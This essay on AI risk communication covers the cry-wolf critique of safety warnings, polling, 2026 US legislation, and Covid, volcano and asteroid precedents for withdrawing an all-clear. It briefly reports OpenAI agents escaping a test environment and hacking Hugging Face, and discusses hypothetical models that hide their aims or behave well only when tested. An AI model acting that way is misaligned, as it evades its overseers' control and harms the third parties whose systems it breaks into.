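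In April 2026 critics cited the GPT-2 episode as a reason to doubt another company's warning. Anthropic had announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding security flaws in software that it would not yet release it widely. Dnes.bg's *Защо компаниите, разработващи ИИ, искат да се страхувате от тях?*, a Bulgarian article based on BBC reporting, pointed out that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had been an executive at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had since acknowledged that the fears about GPT-2 were unfounded.

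The Decoder also recalled GPT-2, but thought there was real evidence this time, because Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. LiFO's Greek article *Είναι το Mythos της Anthropic τόσο έξυπνο και δυνατό που καταντά επικίνδυνο;* said that such claims should normally be treated with scepticism, since Anthropic had built the model, run the tests and stood to gain. It still concluded that Amodei might be right this time. One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and Google, a direct competitor, had joined Anthropic's project to fix them. At least some journalists who remembered the false alarm asked for stronger evidence, and took the new warning seriously when they thought they had it.

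### The 2023 statements and the political turn of 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major laboratory paused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field.

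Governments responded within months. In October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Britain held an international AI Safety Summit in November, and both countries set up AI safety institutes to test models.

The political mood in Washington changed in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week. In June the US Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

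This was not mainly a cry-wolf effect. Vance emphasised economic opportunity. He also suggested that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. That doubt about motive would apply even if every warning so far had come true.

In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that people had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models had stayed close together. In October he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But the administration had changed its policy months before either statement, so the claim that the warnings had failed looks more like a later justification for the change than its cause.

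Public opinion hardly changed during the political turn. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in June 2025. The question covers every kind of worry about AI, including jobs and privacy, so it doesn't measure how many people feared losing control of AI. The results do suggest that changes in public opinion had little to do with the warnings losing their influence in Washington.

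Not every government followed the US federal government, so researchers who lost the trust of one could still find another willing to act. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The argument over crying wolf

Some people who feared an AI catastrophe were uneasy about how much attention the 2023 warnings received. If dangerous systems were still more than ten years away, they reasoned, the public would first see years of useful products and limited harms. By 2028 the warnings might look foolish, just as the danger was becoming serious and political support mattered most. They warned that politicians who had spoken up might be embarrassed, and recommended saying openly that nobody knew when dangerous systems would arrive.

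Others replied that AI would keep changing people's lives so visibly that nobody would dismiss the earlier concern as unfounded. The counter-reply was that useful, apparently harmless products would themselves make people feel safe. By 2026 each side had been partly right. AI had stayed in the news and grown far more capable, and about half of Americans were still worried. But the backlash in Washington came within two years, much sooner than 2028.

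In late 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, said there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He said people were discounting their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". But neither the 2023 letter nor the extinction statement gave a date for a catastrophe, so the lack of one so far doesn't show that they were wrong. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

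One defender of the field asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. Most people who saw the request probably sympathized with the field, so the search was not thorough. But critics who accuse the field of false alarms rarely cite a failed prediction, and Grace, who argued for tolerating false alarms, knows of no safety researcher who made such a prediction about a GPT model.

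This defence has a drawback, because listeners can't use a forecast to check the forecaster's judgment if nobody can test it until 2043. Some policy proposals also made the field look alarmist. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict requirements for models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations. Meta had already released a model above that level, Llama 2, and it caused no catastrophe. A rule can be a modest precaution against a small chance of harm, so proposing one doesn't amount to predicting a disaster. But someone who remembers only that experts wanted strict controls on a model that turned out harmless may well conclude that the experts were wrong.

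In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argues that the warnings did a different kind of damage. He says that people who claimed AGI was close gave the AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation's survival. In his view, this led to faster development and more military use of unreliable systems. He fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive", and still wants society to work harder on AI safety.

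Marcus also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says almost all the forecasts of AI "doomers" have been wrong, but neither of them lists the forecasts. Later events also weakened some of Marcus's own evidence. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human intervention. About a year later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. This makes his confident dismissal of short timelines less persuasive, though it does not prove that AGI is near.

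Marcus's point about publicity is harder to answer, because a warning can advertise a technology even if it is true. A defence ministry that hears AI could soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity also learns that AI could be a powerful weapon. It is much less clear how much difference the warnings made, since the companies had popular products, rich investors and their own reasons to promise AGI, and governments might have wanted the technology anyway.

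Other critics regard the companies' warnings as marketing. Dnes.bg describes the argument that talk of an apocalypse both distracts people from harm AI is already doing and makes it seem that only the companies can handle the danger. Shannon Vallor, a professor of AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh, told the BBC that presenting AI as almost supernaturally dangerous makes people feel powerless. Altman has also accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, though he runs its main competitor and has given frightening warnings of his own.

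The freelance writer Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, used "criti-hype" for criticism that actually promotes the technology it targets. He was writing in October 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Jones complained that journalists repeated round numbers, such as a 10% chance of extinction, without asking for evidence. He listed earlier alarms, linking to a report on the 2023 extinction statement, and wrote that none of it "has come to pass". The statement set no date, so he was treating a warning about the future as a forecast that had already failed.

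Marketing can't explain all the warnings. Hinton had left Google before he signed the extinction statement, and Coxon was leaving the company whose products his warning might have advertised. Companies also may not always profit from caution. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, giving up sales. But caution can also be profitable. LiFO reports that Anthropic planned to charge its partners five times as much for Mythos as for its previous model, even though it was covering the first $100 million of the project's costs.

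In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus proposes government oversight as a way out of this dispute. He praises Anthropic for not releasing the model but suspects that the danger was overstated, and passes on a friend's view that outsiders cannot separate real concern from advertising. An independent inspector would help both sceptics and honest companies, because a company can't prove its sincerity by issuing another warning.

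### How concern returned in 2026

Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that during 2026 AI agents from several large companies broke into the websites of private companies, research institutions and government agencies. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. These incidents did far less harm than the catastrophes researchers had warned about, but the AI systems were doing things nobody had authorised.

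Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. The news agency ANI reported that in September Amodei urged the industry to slow development and Altman said he agreed. According to Axios, President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He dismissed the calls for more regulation, arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

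The public was more receptive to the warnings than the president was. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted between 24 and 28 September. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

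In November the Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll on how much AI and data centres had mattered to voters' choices. The table shows it alongside the Pew and AP-NORC polls.

| Date | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Whether more AI in daily life makes people concerned or excited (Pew) | 38% more concerned than excited |
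| August 2023 | Same question (Pew) | 52% more concerned |
| June 2025 | Same question (Pew) | 50% more concerned |
| September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right (AP-NORC) | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| November 2026 | How much AI and data centres mattered in voting for Congress (exit poll) | 56% a crucial or major factor |

Because the questions differ, the last two rows don't show a rise from 50% to 64% and then a fall to 56%. Without a Pew figure for late 2026, the table can't show how much the incidents changed public opinion. It does show that about half the public was already more worried than excited before the incidents. The incidents probably gave politicians a reason to act on that worry, and may have increased it.

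Warnings about losing control of AI were also only one reason for voters' concern. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many communities opposed for other reasons. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A politician who promised to "do something about AI" could satisfy many of these voters without regulating dangerous models.

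Concern also crossed party lines. Pointer reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But renewed attention had not produced much trust in the politicians who would have to regulate it. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

Earlier warnings did not prevent this return of concern. Commentators such as Jones cited them, and journalists kept mentioning GPT-2, but Trump's main stated reason for opposing regulation was competition with China. Researchers could have met the same objection even if all their predictions had been correct. The new incidents would have contradicted researchers if they had told the public that the danger was over. They never had, so the incidents could confirm part of what they had been saying all along.

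### What governments did about it

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies agreed a voluntary accord on AI safety that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The same day, Vance again defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). His position had changed less than the political mood since his speech in Paris. Even so, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

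Trump also signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of a new era. A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). In late November he said that the financial regulator would soon make companies use the new term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) describes the change as part of an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image. The government had evidently noticed that people were worried about AI, but changing its name does not make it safer.

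At a meeting on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee at each company review compliance by then. These promises are more specific than those of September, and auditors could find problems the companies would have missed. But a company that broke a promise would be embarrassed without facing a legal penalty.

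Congress considered stronger measures. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, Stan (2026) described a draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Congress then went into recess for the election. More proposals followed, including one from Anthropic and an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

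| Proposal | What it would do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee in late November |
| FRONTIER Act | Set federal rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Under revision in November |
| Senate draft | Impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | Draft in September |
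| Sanders and Casar bills | Pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence | In committee in November |
| Anthropic's proposal | Require safety tests and outside evaluators | Private draft in November |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer proposal | Set broad AI safety rules | Outline published on 19 November |

Some of these proposals might not cover the danger that prompted them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as drafted might not have applied to it. Lawmakers had responded within two days, leaving little time to work out what kind of rule would have helped.

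Anthropic's draft bill would make it hard for the government to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably cause a disaster in the near term, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories had yet caused harm on that scale. The government could act before any harm occurred, but it would need convincing evidence of an unprecedented danger and would depend partly on experts whom the judge believed.

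According to Landes, bills from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the government had a safety review in place, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. Leading developers passed that level years ago. If Congress adopted the bills and the affected models proved harmless, critics could accuse safety advocates of raising another false alarm, as critics did after the low thresholds proposed in 2023.

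The election made a law more likely but not certain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone voted. Any strong law would therefore need Republican support, and probably the president's consent.

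AI safety had some Republican support. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, and it plans to investigate serious incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. But AI safety competed with other technology issues. Lau and colleagues list data centres, surveillance, chip sales to China and the White House's ties to the industry among the subjects Democrats planned to investigate. Committee leaders were also lobbying against a special panel on AI because it might take work away from their committees.

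By early December, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Congress had not passed a binding law on the safety of the most powerful models. That is not long compared with earlier cases, such as the nearly two years biologists waited for federal guidelines on genetic engineering. The new Congress would not meet until January 2027.

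## How the wording of an all-clear affects a later alarm

If AI researchers gave an all-clear, they could say "alignment is solved" or "current models look safe, and we will keep testing new ones." Both statements could rest on the same evidence, but a later alarm would contradict only the first. Several experiments have tested whether cautious wording protects a speaker who turns out to be wrong. Many used announcements about Covid-19, because official advice changed often during the pandemic.

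### Experiments with statements that proved wrong

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment from November 2020, before most people knew how well the Covid-19 vaccines worked. 328 British adults were asked to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group read a confident announcement that the vaccine was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift its restrictions. The other group read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then read that, a week later, the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

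Trust in the representative fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had read the confident version. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations. After the bad news, a randomly chosen reader of the cautious version would be more trusting than a randomly chosen reader of the confident version about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further after the confident version, though the two groups did not clearly differ in willingness afterwards.

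The 40% figure was outside the cautious range too, so both speakers were wrong, but people forgave the cautious one more easily. Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally. Batteux and colleagues had expected caution to lower trust at first, because an earlier study found that very vague statements about a vaccine did. They suggest it didn't because people living through a pandemic were already used to uncertainty.

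The cautious announcement combined a range, a reason for the range and weaker promises, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The week's delay was also imaginary, and real listeners might have forgotten the announcement by then. Batteux and colleagues add that people may take uncertainty as honesty in a politician but as incompetence in a doctor. People may judge AI researchers more as they judge doctors, since both speak as experts.

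Batteux and colleagues summarise earlier research in other fields, most of which is consistent with their findings. People who learned that a terrorist attack had happened found intelligence forecasters more credible, and blamed them less, if the forecasters had admitted uncertainty. Financial forecasters who had ignored uncertainty lost more trust when they were wrong, although investors did not withdraw their money. A study of geological forecasts found no difference.

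*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments on Covid-19 projections, run with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in science in some contexts, while playing it down could raise support in the short term. When a projection was later reversed, that gain could shrink, and trust in science could even fall. Confident claims may therefore win more support until they are reversed. Researchers who had just concluded that alignment was easy would not expect a reversal, so they would be most tempted to sound confident.

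Criticism from Democratic politicians also damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans did, possibly because people took more notice of critics they expected to support the scientists. If so, a dispute among AI safety researchers about whether to renew the alarm could do more harm than attacks from people who had always dismissed it.

An online experiment with 1,900 Americans in early April 2020 tested something closer to a false all-clear. All the participants saw the latest CDC projection of Covid-19 deaths. The researchers also reminded some of them that President Trump had earlier played down the threat, and these people were less likely to revise their own estimates in response to the projection and reported less trust in the government. The president's false reassurance had weakened a warning from a different source, the CDC. AI researchers who had never called alignment easy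 could likewise be believed less because others had.

Political scientists have studied a similar problem, how the public judges a president who makes a threat and then backs down. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) tested whether citing new information would soften the public's disapproval. In their experiment, 39% of people approved of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down because of new information, compared with 33% for one who had stayed out from the start. The difference was not statistically significant. These figures come from Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, who repeated the test with 2,226 Americans recruited online and added a case in which a president promises to stay out of a war and then joins it.

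| What the president said he would do | What he did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Send troops | Stayed out, with no explanation | 29% |
| Send troops | Stayed out because of new information | 65% |
| Send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Stay out | Sent troops, with no explanation | 41% |
| Stay out | Sent troops because of new information | 51% |

The president lost 22 points by abandoning the threat without explanation, compared with staying out all along. The president lost 12 points by joining the war after promising to stay out, compared with having threatened to join from the start. With new information, the first loss became a 14-point gain and the second shrank to 2 points, too little to distinguish from no loss.

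Researchers who renewed their alarm after an all-clear would resemble the president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, so the smaller penalty and the effect of new information are encouraging. But the survey simply told people that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with him. AI researchers would have to persuade listeners that their new information was real while critics disputed it. The survey also measured approval of a decision, which is different from belief in a warning.

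Levy and colleagues think people may have understood the promise to stay out as meaning "at this time", which would make the later decision look less inconsistent. "Alignment is solved" leaves little room for that reading. A statement explicitly limited to the present would not rely on listeners to infer the limit.

### The American mask advice of 2021

On 13 May 2021 the CDC said that fully vaccinated people could stop wearing masks in most places. About eleven weeks later, with the Delta variant spreading, it asked them to wear masks indoors again in areas with high transmission. The public saw a real all-clear withdrawn, though not as part of an experiment.

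YouGov found that the CDC's all-clear on masks did little to increase trust in the agency's medical guidance. Ramjee, Pollack and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic*, analysed about 321,000 American tweets about masks from the weeks before and after the announcement. Afterwards, the share of negative tweets rose by 3.4 percentage points, and words associated with trust became slightly less common. Twitter users are not typical of the public, and people may have been angry about masks without being angry at the CDC.

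When the CDC reversed its advice in July, trust in the agency changed little at first. The Societal Experts Action Network's *COVID-19 Survey Summary* (2021), a digest of American polls, reports that 66% of respondents trusted the CDC to provide accurate information in a poll taken within a week of the reversal, essentially the same as in previous months. About six in ten thought the new advice was a good idea, but 49% approved of how the CDC had handled its mask guidelines overall and 44% disapproved.

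Gallup (2021) found a clearer change when it asked whether the CDC had communicated a clear plan of action. Just before the reversal, 39% agreed that it had and 32% disagreed. By 16–22 August, 32% agreed and 41% disagreed. The reversal probably contributed, but ratings of President Biden's communication also worsened that month and infections were rising sharply, so some people may have given lower ratings to everyone in charge.

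A survey experiment gives some idea of whether people still followed the CDC after the reversal. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, asked more than 30,000 Americans in June 2021, and a similar number in September, who should wear masks in indoor public places. A randomly chosen half also saw which answer matched the CDC's current recommendation. Seeing this raised support for the recommended answer by 6 points in June but by only 1.5 points in September.

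The three-quarters drop in the prompt's effect is consistent with the CDC having lost some credibility but doesn't demonstrate it. Without the prompt, 68% of people supported the September recommendation, compared with only 24% for the June one, so far fewer people were left to persuade. Nearly everyone had also heard about the new advice by early August, according to the Societal Experts Action Network, and a reminder can't add much to what people already know.

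The evidence from a longer period is worse for the CDC. Pew Research Center's *Increasing Public Criticism, Confusion Over COVID-19 Response in U.S.* found in early 2022 that 60% of Americans said changes to official recommendations had confused them. Positive ratings of public health officials had fallen by 10 percentage points since August 2021. The question about confusion was not limited to masks, and by then the advice had changed on many other subjects too.

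Delta gave people an obvious reason for the July reversal, which may be why most accepted it. But the CDC could have prepared them better. *Trumping the Centers for Disease Control* describes wide criticism of the agency for being slow to relax its mask advice for vaccinated people and then changing it without warning. By February 2022 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, was saying she wanted to give people a break from masks when infections were low, and to be able to "reach for them again" if things got worse. If the CDC had said this in May 2021, the July reversal would have been consistent with its earlier advice.

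Germany tried something like this from the beginning. *National health governance, science and the media* compares the German, Swedish and British responses in 2020 and describes how German politicians repeatedly admitted that they had limited information. This made it much easier for them to change their messages. Confidence in the German government still fell between the first and second waves of infection, though only about half as much as in Britain, where the government had claimed to follow the science. It fell least in Sweden, where officials had also claimed that their advice rested on evidence. The three countries' policies and death rates differed so much that the wording of their announcements may explain little of the difference in confidence.

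Poor communication about one subject may also make people doubt what they hear about others. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of this group complained that key information was missing, including about uncertainties. These people were explaining their own doubts, and some probably had those doubts before the pandemic. Still, if AI researchers issued an overconfident all-clear about losing control of AI, people might also doubt them on other subjects, such as cyberattacks.

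### A volcano notice and an asteroid forecast

Scientists who monitor natural hazards expect to raise and lower their warnings many times, and some have designed alert systems for doing so. Events at Mammoth Lakes, a ski town in eastern California at the edge of a large volcanic basin called Long Valley, showed why this is useful. In May 1980, a week after Mount St Helens erupted in Washington State, several strong earthquakes struck the area. The US Geological Survey later found that the middle of the basin had risen by about 25 centimetres.

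In May 1982 the Survey issued a "notice of potential volcanic hazard" for Long Valley, the lowest of its three alert levels. The notice did not predict an eruption. The Los Angeles Times published the story just ahead of a holiday weekend, before local officials had received the notice. Residents were furious and blamed the Survey for lost business and falling house prices. No eruption followed. The county built a second road out of town, which became known as the Mammoth Scenic Loop, as an escape route in case of an eruption.

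The economists Bernknopf, Brookshire and Thayer (1990) later examined the effects of this notice and others about earthquakes in the area, and found that the notices had affected investment but had not reduced the number of visitors. The 1982 notice had given residents a frightening possibility without a probability. The economists recommended telling people the probability of an event over time, which they thought would prevent unnecessary damage to the local economy.

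The Survey first responded in 1983 by dropping the two lower levels of its system and keeping a single formal warning for serious danger. That spared towns from mild alerts, but it left scientists without a formal way to say that a volcano had become somewhat more worrying. In 1991 they introduced a five-level scheme for Long Valley, and in 1997 they replaced it with four colours, from green to red. For each level, they listed the kind of activity that would trigger it and how the Survey would respond. When earthquakes increased again in late 1997, the Survey kept the colour at green because the activity had not reached the published threshold for yellow.

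Under such a scheme, moving from yellow to green means only that the activity has fallen below a level published in advance. It does not mean the earlier alert was a mistake. It is hard to say how much the scheme itself improved relations with the town, because scientists and local officials had also had years to get to know one another.

Astronomers gave a more precise example in 2025 with asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile had discovered the previous December. It was perhaps 40–90 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issued a notice in late January because the chance of impact had passed 1%, its threshold for an asteroid of this size. NASA's published estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to a few thousandths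 of one per cent within a week.

This rise and fall is mathematically normal, even though it looks like an alarm followed by an embarrassing retreat. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long, with every point equally likely. The chance of impact is then 1%. Better observations shorten the line to about 33 Earth-widths. One time in three, the Earth is still on the line and the chance rises to 3%. Otherwise it falls to zero, so the average is still 1%. In most near misses, the estimate should therefore climb to a figure like 3% before it collapses.

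Space agencies explained this while the estimate was still rising, and said it would probably fall to zero. The all-clear also covered only the Earth. By June 2025 NASA was giving the asteroid about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, and it did not have to retract anything it had said in February.

AI is a harder case than the asteroid. More observations of an asteroid reliably narrow the estimate of its path, and everyone agrees on how to calculate it, but more tests of today's AI models may reveal very little about later ones. The public also had to do almost nothing about the asteroid warning, so few people had a reason to resent it, while people in Mammoth Lakes believed that the volcano notice had cost the town money. AI rules would cost companies money too, so people would probably react worse if experts retreated from an AI warning than they did when astronomers retreated from the asteroid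 warning.

### What an AI stand-down could say

A cautious AI all-clear could give a probability, say which systems it covers, describe its evidence, name the observation that would reverse it and name whoever will keep watch. It doesn't have to be long. In this example, all the figures are invented:

> We now estimate about a 2% chance, down from 10%, that an AI model built with today's methods will escape human control and cause a disaster in the next two years. This estimate covers only models whose work people can still check. It relies on tests of twelve models by three independent teams, which found no hidden aims. If a later test finds a model with hidden aims, we will withdraw the estimate. A public laboratory will test every new leading model and publish the results. Even a 2% risk justifies the cost of that testing. This statement expires in two years.

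Suppose eighteen months later the laboratory finds a model that behaved well only when it could tell it was being tested. Before anyone considered the new danger, researchers who had said "alignment is solved" would have to explain why they had been wrong. Researchers who had published the longer statement would be doing what they had promised. They would still have to explain why the model was dangerous, but they could point to a sentence they had published before anyone knew about the problem.

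The named observation matters most to listeners who distrust the researchers. In the earlier worked example, a listener who suspected the researchers of following fashion put the danger at about 8% after the all-clear and at only 16% after they reluctantly renewed their alarm. Suppose instead that an outside laboratory reports the observation, and that it would do so with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.02 if it is not. Her odds of danger then rise 25-fold, which brings her probability to about 67%, and she needs to trust only the laboratory, not the researchers.

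This depends on choosing a good test. If the same observation turned up in 20% of safe cases, her estimate would reach only about 17%, hardly better than relying on the researchers' word. "Signs of deception" would be a poor test, because today's models already produce minor examples and critics could dispute what counted. Researchers would have to agree on the test beforehand and try it on models with planted faults, to see how often it missed them or raised a false alarm.

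Saying which systems an all-clear covers would make it harder to mistake a judgment about current models, like Hubinger's, for a promise about future ones. The WHO could have protected itself the same way by calling swine flu "mild so far".

The 2% estimate needs the accompanying sentence about testing because a low number can reassure people too much, as LeClerc and Joslyn found with road salting. One bad event also can't prove the estimate wrong, since things with a 2% chance do happen. That protects the researchers, but a sceptic could fairly call it an excuse prepared in advance. She can more easily hold them to their promise to withdraw the estimate after a particular test result.

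### Objections

Most people would never read the whole statement. The 1982 notice at Long Valley was the mildest the U.S. Geological Survey could issue, and residents still heard that a volcano might be about to erupt. A headline writer could reduce the AI statement to "Experts say AI danger has passed", and critics would quote that headline when researchers raised the alarm again. Researchers can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by including the condition in even the shortest version, for example "AI models safe so far, testing continues".

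Hedged language may also fail to move politicians. Some people who want urgent limits on AI argue that careful estimates suit researchers but that governments act on plain, confident demands. They think overconfidence hurts credibility mainly among technical experts, whose votes and budgets matter less. The results on Covid-19 projections are some evidence for this, since playing down uncertainty could raise support at first. But this argument applies mostly to alarms. Researchers giving an all-clear aren't asking politicians for urgent action, so they have less to gain from sounding certain. They could hedge the all-clear and still state a later alarm plainly, provided the named observation had occurred.

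More worryingly, the observation may never come even though the danger is real. The kind of AI system Hubinger fears, which behaves well until its release, might pass every test in the statement and so never produce the signal the researchers were waiting for. The sample statement expires for this reason. Unless someone renewed it on fresh evidence, it would lapse, and nobody would have to announce a reversal. Expiry alone is weak protection, though, because busy researchers could renew the statement each time as a formality.

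Companies can also rewrite conditional promises. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, and reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

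Anthropic went further when it dropped a safety pledge in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and the pledge would have mattered most when it was hard to keep.

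A promise to withdraw an all-clear is easier to keep than a promise to stop building a product, since researchers only have to say something. It would still be hard for those whose employers were selling the model. Naming the trigger precisely gives them some reason to keep the promise. Levy and colleagues suggest that the public may have punished the abandoned threat more heavily because it specified exactly what would set it off, which made the inconsistency easy to see. The same would apply to researchers who kept quiet after their own condition was met.

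AI researchers could, however, quietly change the condition first. The Geological Survey changed its alert levels within about a year of the anger at Mammoth Lakes, even though it had no product to sell. Researchers could make such a change harder by giving the laboratory control of the test and the right to announce the result without their consent. They could also publish any proposed change several months before it took effect, giving outsiders time to ask whether a model was about to fail.
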